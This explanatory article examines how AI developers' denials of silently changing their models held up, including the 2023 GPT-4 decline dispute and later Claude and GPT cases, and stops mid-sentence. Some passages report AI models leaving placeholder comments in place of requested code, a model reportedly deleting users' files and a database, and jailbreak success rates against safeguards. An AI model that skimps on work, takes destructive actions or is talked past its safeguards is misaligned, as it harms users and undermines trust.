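# Developers' denials that they had silently changed their AI models, and how those denials held up

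## What can change behind an unchanged model name

Users of AI chatbots and coding assistants often complain that a model has got worse since its release, and the developer often replies that it has not changed or weakened the model. In an early case in 2023, users accused OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, of making GPT-4 "dumber", and OpenAI denied having made significant changes to its models after release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, answered similar complaints in 2025 and 2026.

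Such denials are hard to judge, partly because the word "model" has two meanings. In the narrow sense, a model is its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how it responds to text. In the everyday sense, it is the whole system that answers when a user picks a name from a menu, including much software besides the weights. A developer can change nearly all of this software without changing the name.

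Outsiders cannot inspect the system behind a model name, so they have little to go on except the developer's word. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on detecting swapped models, describes how customers select and pay for a model by name but receive only text. If a provider answered some of the requests with a different model, no single response would reveal it. Businesses that have built products on a model and researchers who have published results under its name need to know whether that name still refers to the same thing.

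### From the screen to the answer

When a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug, the request first goes to the harness, the program around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and sends its requests. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), describes how Codex builds a prompt from instructions, a list of tools, a note on the folder it is working in and the user's message. The model returns either a final answer or a request to run a tool, for instance to list the files in the folder. Codex runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again until the model stops requesting tools. Codex sends the earlier conversation with each new user message. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in.

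A developer can change which tools the model has, what the harness tells it about its surroundings, and how soon the harness shortens the conversation history. A model that receives only half of a conversation will seem forgetful, whatever its weights. OpenAI publishes the code for its Codex harness, so a patient programmer could find such a change there. Users of a closed harness or an ordinary chat app would see only the change in the model's behavior.

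Some customers use neither an app nor a harness, but reach the model through the API, the interface that programs use to send requests to a model. Changes to an app or a harness do not affect these customers, which is one reason two honest customers can disagree about whether a model has declined.

The system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer puts before the user's own text, can also change. One added sentence about length or tone can affect every answer. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's apps use such a prompt at the start of every conversation, and the company updates it periodically, but the updates do not apply to the API. For each current model, Anthropic publishes only the version of the core prompt that it uses in some chats with web search turned off. In Codex, the harness supplies the instructions and the tools, but Bolin notes that OpenAI's server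 controls the content of the system message, so reading all of the public code does not reveal the whole prompt. Hidden instructions can have a large effect on the text. *AgentProv* (2026) found that two existing tests for swapped models raised a false alarm more than half the time when system prompts were added to honestly served models.

The request also includes settings. The most important here is reasoning effort, which sets how much a model thinks before it answers. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels for that model, from "low" to "max". According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, more thinking generally gives better output, but the customer waits longer and uses up their allowance faster. Developers choose the default, and most people never change it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that the company periodically adjusts the default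 thinking time of its reasoning models, and that in January 2026 it lowered two of the settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking. A user might notice that answers arrive sooner, but an API customer who sets the effort explicitly would have no reason to notice a new default in the app.

A router may decide which model answers a request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continuously retrains this router on signals that include when users switch models, so how it sorts requests can change without any announcement of a new model. Usage limits can also trigger a fallback, in which a weaker or stricter model answers in place of the one selected. In March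 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who had exhausted their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking, but did not list the smaller model in the menu. Whether users notice a fallback depends mostly on whether the app labels it.

Safeguards can change the answer to a request while the model name stays the same. Safety classifiers, programs that check text for dangerous content, can block an answer or hand the question to a stricter model, and a developer can make them more or less sensitive at any time. A safeguard can also leave the selected model in place but make it less useful, which is harder to notice than a refusal because the weakened answer looks like an ordinary bad one. Claude Fable 5 at first had such a safeguard for some requests about developing advanced language models, and Anthropic then replaced it with a visible fallback, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts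 in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The remaining component is the serving system, the hardware and software that run the weights and turn a request into an answer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how faults in this system, including misdirected requests, degraded some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. (A postmortem is a developer's published account of a fault, its causes and its repair.) Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Each needs its own optimizations, and Anthropic aims for equal quality on all of them. The weights yield a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word, and other code picks one at random according to those probabilities. An error in the picking can spoil a sentence that the weights would have got right.

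A developer can also save money in the serving system by rounding the model's weights, for example by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) treats this as the realistic covert way to cheat a customer, and finds that an outsider's chance of detecting it depends on the model and the test questions. Rounding makes a denial hard to judge, because the developer has changed the weights slightly without retraining the model.

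API customers get some clues about changes to a model's configuration. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for programmers, says that the company makes "necessary changes" to model configurations and that a field in the response, the system fingerprint, can reveal them. Other clues are no longer available. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not supply log probabilities, which show how likely each word was according to the model. With those figures, an outsider could detect small shifts that are not visible in the text alone.

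Whether the weights can change behind a model name depends largely on the kind of name. A snapshot is one fixed set of weights released under a dated or numbered name. An alias is a general name that the developer can point to a new snapshot. The two are easy to confuse because their names can look alike. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot. OpenAI updated its alias "chat-latest" on October 7 and again on November 24, 2026, with a notice each time.

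The names in a chat app's menu can be even less specific. In August 2026, "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to one version in ChatGPT and an older one in Codex, so OpenAI's system card for the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguished them by month. Customers who request a snapshot through the API have some protection against this ambiguity, but chat users get whichever version the name refers to that day.

Developers announce many of these changes. A change is silent if it alters what users get under the same model name and the developer doesn't tell them at the time. It still counts as silent if the developer explains it in a postmortem weeks later. The term covers accidents as well as decisions, regardless of motive.

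### How a true denial can mislead

An invented example shows how much the two senses of "model" can differ. An accountant checks contracts with a paid chatbot that runs a model named Heron 3. On Monday she uploads an 80-page contract, asks about the notice period, and gets the correct answer, which is on page 52. That night the developer changes the app so that it passes only the first 30 pages of a long document to Heron 3, because people have complained about slow replies. On Tuesday she asks the same question about the same contract and gets the answer that it has no notice period.

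An accountant complains online that Heron 3 has become stupid. A programmer sends all 80 pages of her document through the API, gets the right answer and tells her she is imagining things. The developer writes, "We have not changed the model." That is true of the weights, but the accountant was complaining about her answers, which are in fact worse.

### Four things a denial may claim

Denials make up to four separate claims, and both developers and their critics tend to slide from one to another.

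A single documented change refutes a developer's claim that "nothing changed", but confirming the claim requires the full record of every layer it covers, which only the developer has. The scope of the wording therefore matters. Anthropic promises not to update "the weights or configuration" of an existing model ID, but a customer who read only that promise would expect more consistency than Anthropic offers. Further down the same page, Anthropic warns that the router, the safety classifiers and the code that picks the next word can all change, and that such an update is the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave differently.

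A developer who says that nothing got worse is making a claim about results, which can be true even if the developer changed many things. Testing the claim requires running the same tasks before and after the suspected change, many times each, because models by default give varying answers to the same question. The developer's own tests are evidence, but they aren't conclusive. Anthropic conceded that its evaluations in the summer of 2025 had missed the decline that users were reporting. A denial may also cover only the model. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes an April 2026 post in which an Anthropic account wrote that "the models themselves didn't regress" and placed the fault in the harness. People who used the models through Claude Code had still been getting worse work.

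Testing a model's answers cannot settle the claim that "nothing was done on purpose", because the claim is about intent. The useful evidence is a record of who decided what and what they knew at the time, such as internal messages, test results from before the decision, or testimony from staff. Even such a record leaves room for argument. Anthropic wrote in the same month, "We never intentionally degrade our models." In the same account, it explained that it had lowered a default effort level after its tests showed that doing so slightly reduced intelligence and greatly shortened waits. Whether a reader accepts the statement depends on whether they think degrading a model on purpose means aiming for worse answers or includes accepting a known loss in return for speed.

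"Nothing was done to save computing power" is a narrower denial because it rules out only one motive. Anthropic made this claim in 2025 when it wrote that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Outsiders could test part of this by measuring quality at busy and quiet hours over a long period. They would need the developer's records of cost and capacity to check the motive, and even those might not settle it, because a shorter thinking time both speeds up the reply and lowers the developer's costs. Saving computing power is also not a sign of bad faith. In *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), OpenAI advertises savings at every major layer of its system. If the answers stay as good, a developer can make such savings and still truthfully deny having reduced quality to achieve them.

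### The four verdicts

Whether a denial held up depends on what the developer said, which product it was about, and when the developer said it. It does not depend on how readers interpreted the denial or how the developer might have worded it more carefully.

A denial *held* if later evidence confirms everything it claimed. It *held in part* if the evidence supports some of its claims and refutes others, or if it was true of one layer but false of another that its wording also covered. It was *contradicted* if the evidence refutes its main claim. It is *unresolved* if there is too little evidence to decide, even if nothing has since emerged to contradict it.

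In the Heron case, the denial "we have not changed the weights" held up, but the facts contradicted "nothing in the app has changed." Theumbrella claim "We have not retrained Heron 3, and its answers in the app are as good as ever" held up in part. If the developer had added that the cut to 30 pages had nothing to do with costs, that claim would have stayed unresolved until someone produced the reasoning behind the decision.

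Much of the evidence about real denials comes from the developers themselves. A developer's admission in a postmortem that it broke something is fairly safe to believe, because it goes against the developer's own interest. If the developer adds that it never meant any harm, it is repeating its denial, and that claim still needs independent support.

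## OpenAI's denials that GPT-4 had got worse

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by May some of its most regular users thought it was getting worse. New York Magazine collected their remarks from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One user found ChatGPT's answers "a little cagier", and another had no doubt that it had become much worse at coding. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Vice President Denies They’re Making ChatGPT Stupider* quotes a June 3 forum post in which a user compared GPT-4 to a Ferrari that had turned into a beaten-up pickup after a month. By July thousands of people had replied in agreement to a Reddit post about ChatGPT being "nerfed", gamers' slang for weakened. Some suspected OpenAI of saving money, and others blamed its efforts to make the model safer. There was some reason to be cautious about these complaints, since early users had made the same accusation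 about a month after ChatGPT first came out.

OpenAI's first answer came from Logan Kilpatrick, who worked with its outside developers. "The API does not just change without us telling you," he wrote, adding that its models were static. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) pointed out that this covered the API but not ChatGPT, which he suspected was updated far more often. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI comments on reports of GPT-4 performance loss*, Kilpatrick said that the GPT-4 model in the API had stayed the same since mid-March, while the one in ChatGPT was "always changing". He also said that he used ChatGPT for hours a day and had noticed no decline.

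On June 13 OpenAI announced new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, its older and cheaper model. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) described them as the first update to these models and gave two weeks' notice that the alias "gpt-4" would point to the new snapshot, gpt-4-0613, from June 27. Developers could keep the March snapshot by requesting gpt-4-0314. Some developers disliked the new versions, but the snapshot names let them specify which version they were complaining about. Virtualization Review's *New OpenAI Functions Flop Amid 'More Stupid' Dev Complaints* (2023) quotes one who found the new GPT-3.5 significantly worse in French.

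The notice is consistent with Kilpatrick's claim that the API did not change without warning. It is harder to confirm whether the March model stayed the same until June, because that would take repeated tests of the API through the spring, and the best-known outside study compared only the March and June snapshots. His denial is therefore unconfirmed, though nothing contradicts it. It also did little to answer complaints about ChatGPT.

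### Welinder's reply

On July 12 Business Insider reported users' complaints that GPT-4 had become "lazier" and "dumber", and linked them to talk of a radical redesign. The next day Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, answered on Twitter: "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber." He said the company made "each new version smarter than the previous one", and hypothesized that the complaints came from heavy users who were noticing flaws they had missed at first.

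Welinder denied that GPT-4's results had declined, but he never said that nothing had changed. His second sentence implies that OpenAI was releasing new versions of GPT-4. Later press summaries nonetheless described his statement as a denial of significant changes to the model. He also claimed that GPT-4 had improved, without saying how anyone should measure "smarter". He did not mention costs, although a widely viewed claim was circulating that OpenAI had degraded GPT-4 to save computation.

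Welinder's hypothesis about heavy users could be true of some users, or of none, whether or not GPT-4 had declined. He had no published evidence for it in July 2023, but researchers have since tested it on models that did not change.

Welinder also asked for examples of decline and promised to investigate them. Business Insider reports that several people said they had sent him some privately, and that another user pointed him to a startup founder's finding that GPT-4 had got worse at labeling data. According to The Decoder, one example in the replies showed GPT-4 getting an answer right only on the second attempt, and Welinder called it a bug.

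### The prime number test

Within a week, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) released *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, which became part of the dispute. The study compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 through the API. Its first version tested them on four tasks: deciding whether a number is prime, answering sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles.

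The prime-number result made the headlines. When asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, the March version of GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time and the June version only 2.4%. GPT-3.5 improved over the same period, from 7.4% to 86.8%. Fortune (2023) described the test as repeatedly asking the models a single question, whether 17,077 is prime, which made the result sound even stranger.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor showed that the test was flawed because all 500 numbers were prime and the correct answer was therefore always yes.

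A program that knows nothing about arithmetic could call a number prime 97.6% of the time, whatever the number is, and another could do so 2.4% of the time. A test could give both programs the 500 primes, then 500 composite numbers, which are divisible by a smaller number other than 1.

| | Right on 500 primes | Right on 500 composites | Right on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that nearly always answers "prime" | 488 | 12 | 500 |
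| Program that nearly always answers "composite" | 12 | 488 | 500 |

On the primes alone, replacing the first program with the second looks like a severe decline. On the full set, both score 50%, the same as random guessing. Neither program can tell primes from other numbers, so the replacement changes the usual answer but loses no ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that something close to this had happened to GPT-4. They gave the models 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. The transcripts also supported their argument. In one, the March GPT-4 correctly listed the possible divisors of 19,997, up to 139, but did no division before answering that none of them worked. Kapoor suggested to Scientific American that OpenAI might have shifted the model's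 default answer by showing it fewer primes and more composites in later training.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou revised the paper in October 2023, this time testing 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, but by less, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version still called nearly every number composite, so it scored about the same as a program that always answers "composite" would. If the March version still recognized about 97.6% of the primes, it must also have recognized about 70% of the composites to reach 84%, which a program that always answers "prime" could not do.

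Narayanan and Kapoor used harder composites, which probably explains why their findings seem to conflict with this result. They had multiplied pairs of primes and excluded every number with a factor below 30, so that no model could succeed just by checking the last digit. The March GPT-4 could probably recognize easy composites but guessed on the difficult ones. A change in the model's default answer accounts for most of the drop from 97.6% to 2.4%. The fairer test still shows a gap of 33 points, which needs another explanation.

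### What else changed between March and June

The revised paper offers an explanation. The researchers had told the models to think step by step, a standard way to get better answers at the time, but the June GPT-4 often ignored the instruction and answered only yes or no. Narayanan and Kapoor saw this too, but thought it mattered little for the questions about primes because the models did not carry out the steps properly anyway.

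The revision added a second arithmetic task, in which the models had to count the "happy" numbers in a range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. When asked for the answer alone, GPT-4 did poorly in both months. Telling it to think step by step raised its accuracy by 56.6 percentage points in March but by only 3.2 in June.

The revision has seven kinds of task in all, and Gary Price (2024) records its publication in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. Its main results for GPT-4 do not all point in one direction:

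| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting happy numbers, answer only | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Counting happy numbers, step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Code accepted exactly as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Code accepted once stripped of other text | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Questions that require several searches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
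| Opinion-poll questions answered at all | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |

The two rows about code come from the same answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou took 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site that checks programming exercises automatically, and told the models to return only code. The June GPT-4 put the quotation marks around its code that chat windows use to format it, and LeetCode rejected the result because the marks are not valid Python. The first version of the paper reported the fall from 52% to 10% without checking whether the code inside the marks worked, and Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the model had lost points for trying to be helpful. A participant in *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)* on OpenAI's forum posted an outside recheck, which found that 35 of the 50 June answers passed once the marks were removed, against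 26 in March. The revised paper reports the same improvement. GPT-4 had got better at these problems for a person copying code out of a chat window, but most of its answers now failed for a company whose software ran the output directly.

Formatting also distorted the search results, but there it made the later GPT-4 look better by comparison. The models had to look things up in Wikipedia through a small harness that accepted replies only in a fixed format. In at least one case the March GPT-4 found the right answer, but the harness rejected it because the format was wrong. So the rise from 1.2% to 37.8% is probably no better a measure of intelligence than the fall in runnable code.

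The last two rows measure willingness to answer. By June GPT-4 often declined poll questions, saying that an AI has no personal opinions, and it refused more of the questions that OpenAI did not want it to answer. A well-known trick for getting around its safeguards worked on 78% of attempts in March and 31% in June. OpenAI would presumably count that as progress. But refusals had also become curt, and the average reply to a sensitive question shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140. A user who met these refusals could easily have concluded that the model had become lazier.

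Chen, Zaharia and Zou attribute much of the decline to a weaker tendency to follow instructions. Their most dramatic figure is somewhat suspect. When they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, but the June version did use brackets and failed because it capitalized the first letter of the word. Other results are stronger evidence. When told not to apologize or mention being an AI, GPT-4 obeyed in 74% of cases in March and 19% in June. It also became worse at combining two simple instructions, such as removing quotation marks and adding a comma to each word, though it followed each one separately about as well as before.

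### Behavior and capability

Narayanan and Kapoor's larger point was that the study measured behavior, while many readers thought it measured capability. A capability is something a model can do given a suitable prompt, and behavior is what the model does with the prompt it gets. So a model may have a capability that a particular prompt fails to bring out.

Narayanan and Kapoor tied the distinction between capability and behavior to how companies build models. Most capabilities come from pretraining, the long and expensive first stage, which a company does not repeat for an existing model. Companies regularly do fine-tuning, a cheaper later stage that shapes how the model converses and what it refuses, and that can bring out or suppress a capability. A model's capabilities should therefore stay much the same from version to version while its behavior changes, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought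 everything in the paper fitted this pattern.

Fine-tuning does change a model's weights, however, so the June GPT-4 was a different model from the March one in the technical sense as well as the everyday one. Zou compared fine-tuning to editing genes, where a change made for one purpose can have effects elsewhere. Kathleen McKeown of Columbia University thought OpenAI's safety work might have affected other abilities in this way, though nobody outside the company could check.

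The distinction clarifies what the study showed, but it is less useful as a defense of the product. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that frustrated users would take little comfort in knowing that the model still had the ability but needed a different prompt. People had spent months learning which prompts worked. Narayanan and Kapoor did not press a second problem, which is that failing to get good answers from a model does not quite prove that it has lost a capability, because an untried prompt might still bring it out. A developer's denial is therefore very hard to refute if it denies only a loss of capability.

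A week after Welinder's denial, OpenAI added a note to its June announcement. The company wrote that most of its measurements had improved, but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", which was why it let API customers stay on a fixed version. It also extended support for the March snapshots until at least June 2024. The note is much more cautious than Welinder's "each new version smarter than the previous one", and the outside results agree with the note. GPT-4 wrote more correct code in June than in March, but did worse on medical questions and step-by-step arithmetic.

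Welinder's denial held up in part. The evidence does not support the accusation that OpenAI had made GPT-4 generally less intelligent, and the newer version was better on some tasks. But his claim was too strong as a statement about every new version. None of this establishes that OpenAI weakened the model on purpose, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his colleagues were not suggesting it.

The study also doesn't show whether the earliest complaints about ChatGPT were justified. People made them in May, before OpenAI had released the June snapshot in the API. They may have noticed one of the changes that Kilpatrick said were always happening in ChatGPT, or they may only have been getting used to the product. Willison leaned toward the second explanation, but he told a reporter in July that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here".

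### The "lazy" GPT-4 of late 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI introduced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, in its API. The Decoder's *OpenAI announces GPT-4 Turbo, assistants, and new API features* reported that OpenAI was also introducing it in ChatGPT. A new wave of complaints soon followed, this time more about unfinished answers than wrong ones. Digital Trends quotes a user who wrote on November 28 that ChatGPT had called a file too long to convert and, when asked for a table, had supplied only the first three lines.

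On December 8, OpenAI said that it had heard the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier" and, unlike Welinder, did not dispute it. "We haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional," the ChatGPT account wrote. The account added that model behavior could be unpredictable and that OpenAI was looking into a fix.

Some readers took this to mean that the model had changed by itself, and one asked how that was possible for something that does nothing until it gets a request. The weights, at least, cannot change unless somebody alters them. OpenAI posted a clarification the same day, which Search Engine Roundtable reproduces. It said that the model had not changed itself, but that differences in behavior could be subtle, that "only a subset of prompts may be degraded", and that customers and staff might take a long time to notice such patterns. In a further post, OpenAI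 described testing new models on fixed evaluations and on live users before deciding whether they were an improvement.

The first post's statement that the model had not been updated since November 11 also means that OpenAI did update it on or about that date, a few days after GPT-4 Turbo's debut and a little over two weeks before the complaint about the table. A user comparing December's answers with October's was therefore comparing different models. The denial ruled out a more recent change, but not the possibility that the November model had been lazier from the start and that people took a few weeks to be sure of it, which is more or less what the clarification suggests.

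### The winter break hypothesis

One person who replied to OpenAI's post had already suggested another possible explanation, that language models get something like seasonal depression. The idea was that models learn from human writing and people do less work in December, so a model that knows the date might imitate them.

Rob Lynch, a product manager at a legal data company, tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task through the API, with a system prompt that set the date in either May or December. He collected 477 answers for each month. Their length averaged 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, about 5% less. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in four million tries.

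The difference in his sample was very probably real, but it falls well short of explaining the complaints. Lynch used one task and measured length, and an answer that is 5% shorter can still be complete, unlike a table that stops after three lines. According to CIO Dive, some people had trouble reproducing the result, and Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the hypothesis unproven. Even if it were true, OpenAI's December statement would have been accurate, because the date would have changed the answers while the weights stayed the same. Zou compared the reports of laziness with the unintended shifts that he and his colleagues had found between March and June.

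### The January repair

On January 25, 2024, OpenAI released another version of GPT-4 Turbo, gpt-4-0125-preview. OpenAI said in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) that the model completed tasks such as writing code more thoroughly and was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". Early the next month, Nagpaul (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* that the company's chief executive had given similar assurances about ChatGPT.

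By then Aider, an open-source coding assistant, had built an independent benchmark to provoke this fault. Its 89 tasks involved reorganizing Python code, and they tended to make GPT-4 Turbo leave a comment such as "include original method body" in place of code. In Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, the November model scored only 20% when it had to give its edits as blocks of text to find and replace, and it left lazy comments in 12 of the tasks. It did much better when Aider asked for unified diffs, a standard format that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. Much of the laziness therefore depended on the edit format Aider requested.

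The January model had mixed results on the same benchmark. It beat the November model with the find-and-replace format, as OpenAI had promised, but did worse with unified diffs, which suited both models better. Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* concluded that the January model was lazier overall. Aider (2024) then found the April version much more prone to lazy coding than either preview, which is hard to reconcile with the winter break hypothesis and also reflects poorly on OpenAI.

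OpenAI's December statement contained two denials, and neither has been confirmed or disproved. The company said that it had not updated the model since November 11. The next GPT-4 Turbo release in the API did come only in January, but outsiders had no record of what ChatGPT was running in between. OpenAI also said that the laziness was not intentional. That is plausible, since users don't want unfinished answers and the company soon tried to fix the fault, but shorter answers also cost less to produce, and no internal record of how OpenAI chose the November model has become public. The admission that some prompts "may be degraded" is easier to believe, because it reflected badly on OpenAI's own product and the company then released a model meant to fix the problem.

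## Why users report decline in models that have not changed

In 2023 Peter Welinder of OpenAI guessed that heavy users of GPT-4 were noticing flaws they had missed at first. A model can also seem to get worse for other reasons while its weights, settings and serving system stay the same. Users come to expect more, or they give the model harder tasks. They may have had unusually good results in their first week by chance. Others are influenced by reading many complaints about bad results, or ask the model whether it has changed and believe its answer.

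The first of these explanations is the only one with a large body of data behind it.

### Harsher verdicts on the same models

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor writes a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer, declares a tie or chooses "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used the site's voting records to test whether people judged the same models differently over time.

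The analysis included only votes on pairs in which both models were fixed, meaning that each was either a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4-0314, or a model whose weights anyone can download. This left 1,260,967 votes on 106 models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Changes were estimated within each pair, so the arrival of better or worse models on the site could not create a trend.

Within the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024. The share rose in all of them, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

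When voters did pick a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often in August as in January, so they had not become careless. The change was in how often they found neither answer good enough. Chen and colleagues explain this with adaptation-level theory, an idea from psychology that people judge a thing against a reference built up from everything similar they have experienced. AI models improved a great deal between May 2023 and August 2024. A typical model on the site at the end of that period would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from the start. Yet across all votes, including those on the newest models, visitors rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

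A change in who was voting could also have produced the trend, for instance if enthusiasts came first and skeptics later. The records identify voters by a code derived from their network address, which allowed a comparison of each voter with their own earlier votes:

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All votes on fixed pairs | 1.71 | 0.18 |
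| Returning voters, each against their own earlier votes | 1.90 | 0.13 |
| Returning voters, each on the same pair at least a month later | 2.30 | 0.68 |
| New voters' first recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 | 0.13 |

The second row covers 24,508 voters seen over at least a month. The third is the most direct comparison but uses only 11,642 votes, so its margin of error is much wider. New voters were also harsher the later they arrived. A first vote in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers than a first vote on the same pair in May 2023. Welinder's hypothesis fits the returning voters well, but it fits the new ones only if they had already used such models elsewhere, as many probably had by 2024.

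Chen and colleagues also looked for causes outside the voters. People might have been asking harder questions, but the rise was still 1.30 points a month on easy, one-message prompts in English. The companies might also have changed how they served a snapshot. New instructions or limits usually alter the length of a model's answers, so the researchers repeated the analysis on models whose answers had stayed about the same length, and found a rise of 1.16 points a month. The rise also persisted between changes to the site's voting page. Across 28 versions of the analysis, the estimates ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month, and all but one were statistically significant. The exception covered prompts that many visitors had sent, the closest test the records allow of the same question put to the same models on different dates. Its estimate of 1.61 points was close to the main one, but there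 were too few votes to be sure of it.

The study relies on the developers' word that a dated snapshot does not change. The downloadable models avoid this problem because their weights are public, and for pairs of those models the rise was larger, at 2.12 points a month. Of the 18 models with enough votes to examine separately, 17 showed a significant rise in rejections, so anyone who tracked them one at a time would have concluded that those 17 had got worse. When the researchers estimated the shared drift from pairs of other models and subtracted it, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

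The data are votes rather than complaints, and a person comparing two anonymous answers on a free website is in a different position from a subscriber whose assistant has just broken a working program. Voters chose to use the site and may be more interested in AI than most people. The data also end in August 2024, well before the disputes of 2025 and 2026. It is impossible to tell from the records whether voters raised their standards or read more closely, or which other models each voter had used.

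Voters' standards seem to rise slowly. At 1.71 points a month, a voter rejects about one more comparison in every 58 than a month earlier, and seeing one strong answer did not make a voter harsher on the next comparison. Rising standards can therefore explain why opinion of a model worsens gradually over half a year, but they are a poor explanation for hundreds of people saying that it broke on the same day.

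### Harder work, lucky weeks and viral disasters

Users tend to attempt larger tasks as their confidence grows. Suppose an assistant consistently succeeds at 95% of a programmer's small scripts and 60% of her changes to a large program. In March, 90% of her requests are for small scripts and the rest are for changes to the large program. By June the split is even, so the share of her requests that fail has risen from 8.5% to 22.5%, and the model seems to her to have declined. The same can happen even if she doesn't attempt anything more ambitious, because the program she is working on gets longer every week.

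Because a model's answers vary at random, some users will see a decline by chance even when their work and the model stay the same. If a million new users each give a model ten tasks a week, and the model succeeds 70% of the time, about 149,000 of them will see nine or ten successes in their first week. Around 130,000 of those will get fewer successes in the second week, although the model has not changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Other users will have an unlucky first week and then see an improvement, but they have less reason to write about it, and some will already have cancelled.

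What people share online can also make an unchanged model seem to be getting worse. In July 2026 Matt Shumer, the head of an AI startup, posted that OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. His post went viral, and a developer reported losing an entire production database. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026) cautioned that there was no statistically reliable evidence to blame the model. That same week OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux announced 6 million active users in a post about Codex and ChatGPT Work, quoted in Willison (2026). If one in 100,000 of them had a disaster on a given day, there would be 60 disasters that day. Doubling the number of users would double the number of disasters, even if the model stayed the same. The model may well have been at fault for the deletions, but the number of posts about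 them is little help in judging whether it had become more likely to delete things.

Asking a model whether it has changed provides almost no useful evidence. Its answers come from its training and the text it is given. It cannot inspect its own weights or compare today's answers with those it gave other people last month, and its training ended before its release, so its training data does not cover anything the developer altered afterward. Even if it names its version correctly, the name may have come from the system prompt. If the accountant in the earlier example had asked Heron 3 whether it had been downgraded, it could have apologized and agreed, or assured her that nothing was different. Either way, it would have had no information that the app was cutting her contract to 30 pages.

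### The BridgeBench claim

In April 2026, a claim of decline based on benchmark scores rather than impressions spread widely. BridgeMind AI, which runs the coding benchmark BridgeBench, announced that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 "is nerfed". *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) reports that the model's accuracy on a test of hallucination (making things up) had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3% within a week, and its rank from second to tenth. BridgeMind took this as proof of reduced reasoning. A claim that hallucinations had risen by 98% also circulated, but on the published scores errors rose from 16.7% to 31.7%, an increase of 90%.

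The computer scientist Paul Calcraft called it "incredibly bad science". The first score came from 6 tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks that both runs included, Claude had scored 87.6% before and 85.4% after, and Calcraft traced most of that small difference to a single fabrication. BridgeMind had not repeated the runs, so nobody could say how often such a fabrication turned up by chance. (His 87.6% does not match BridgeMind's 83.3% for what should be the same run, presumably because one is a composite score and the other is plain accuracy.)

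With six tasks, each is worth 16.7 points, so one failure more or less moves the result further than the whole 15-point drop in the headline. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far apart two such scores typically land by luck, makes the same point more formally. If every task is simply right or wrong, it is

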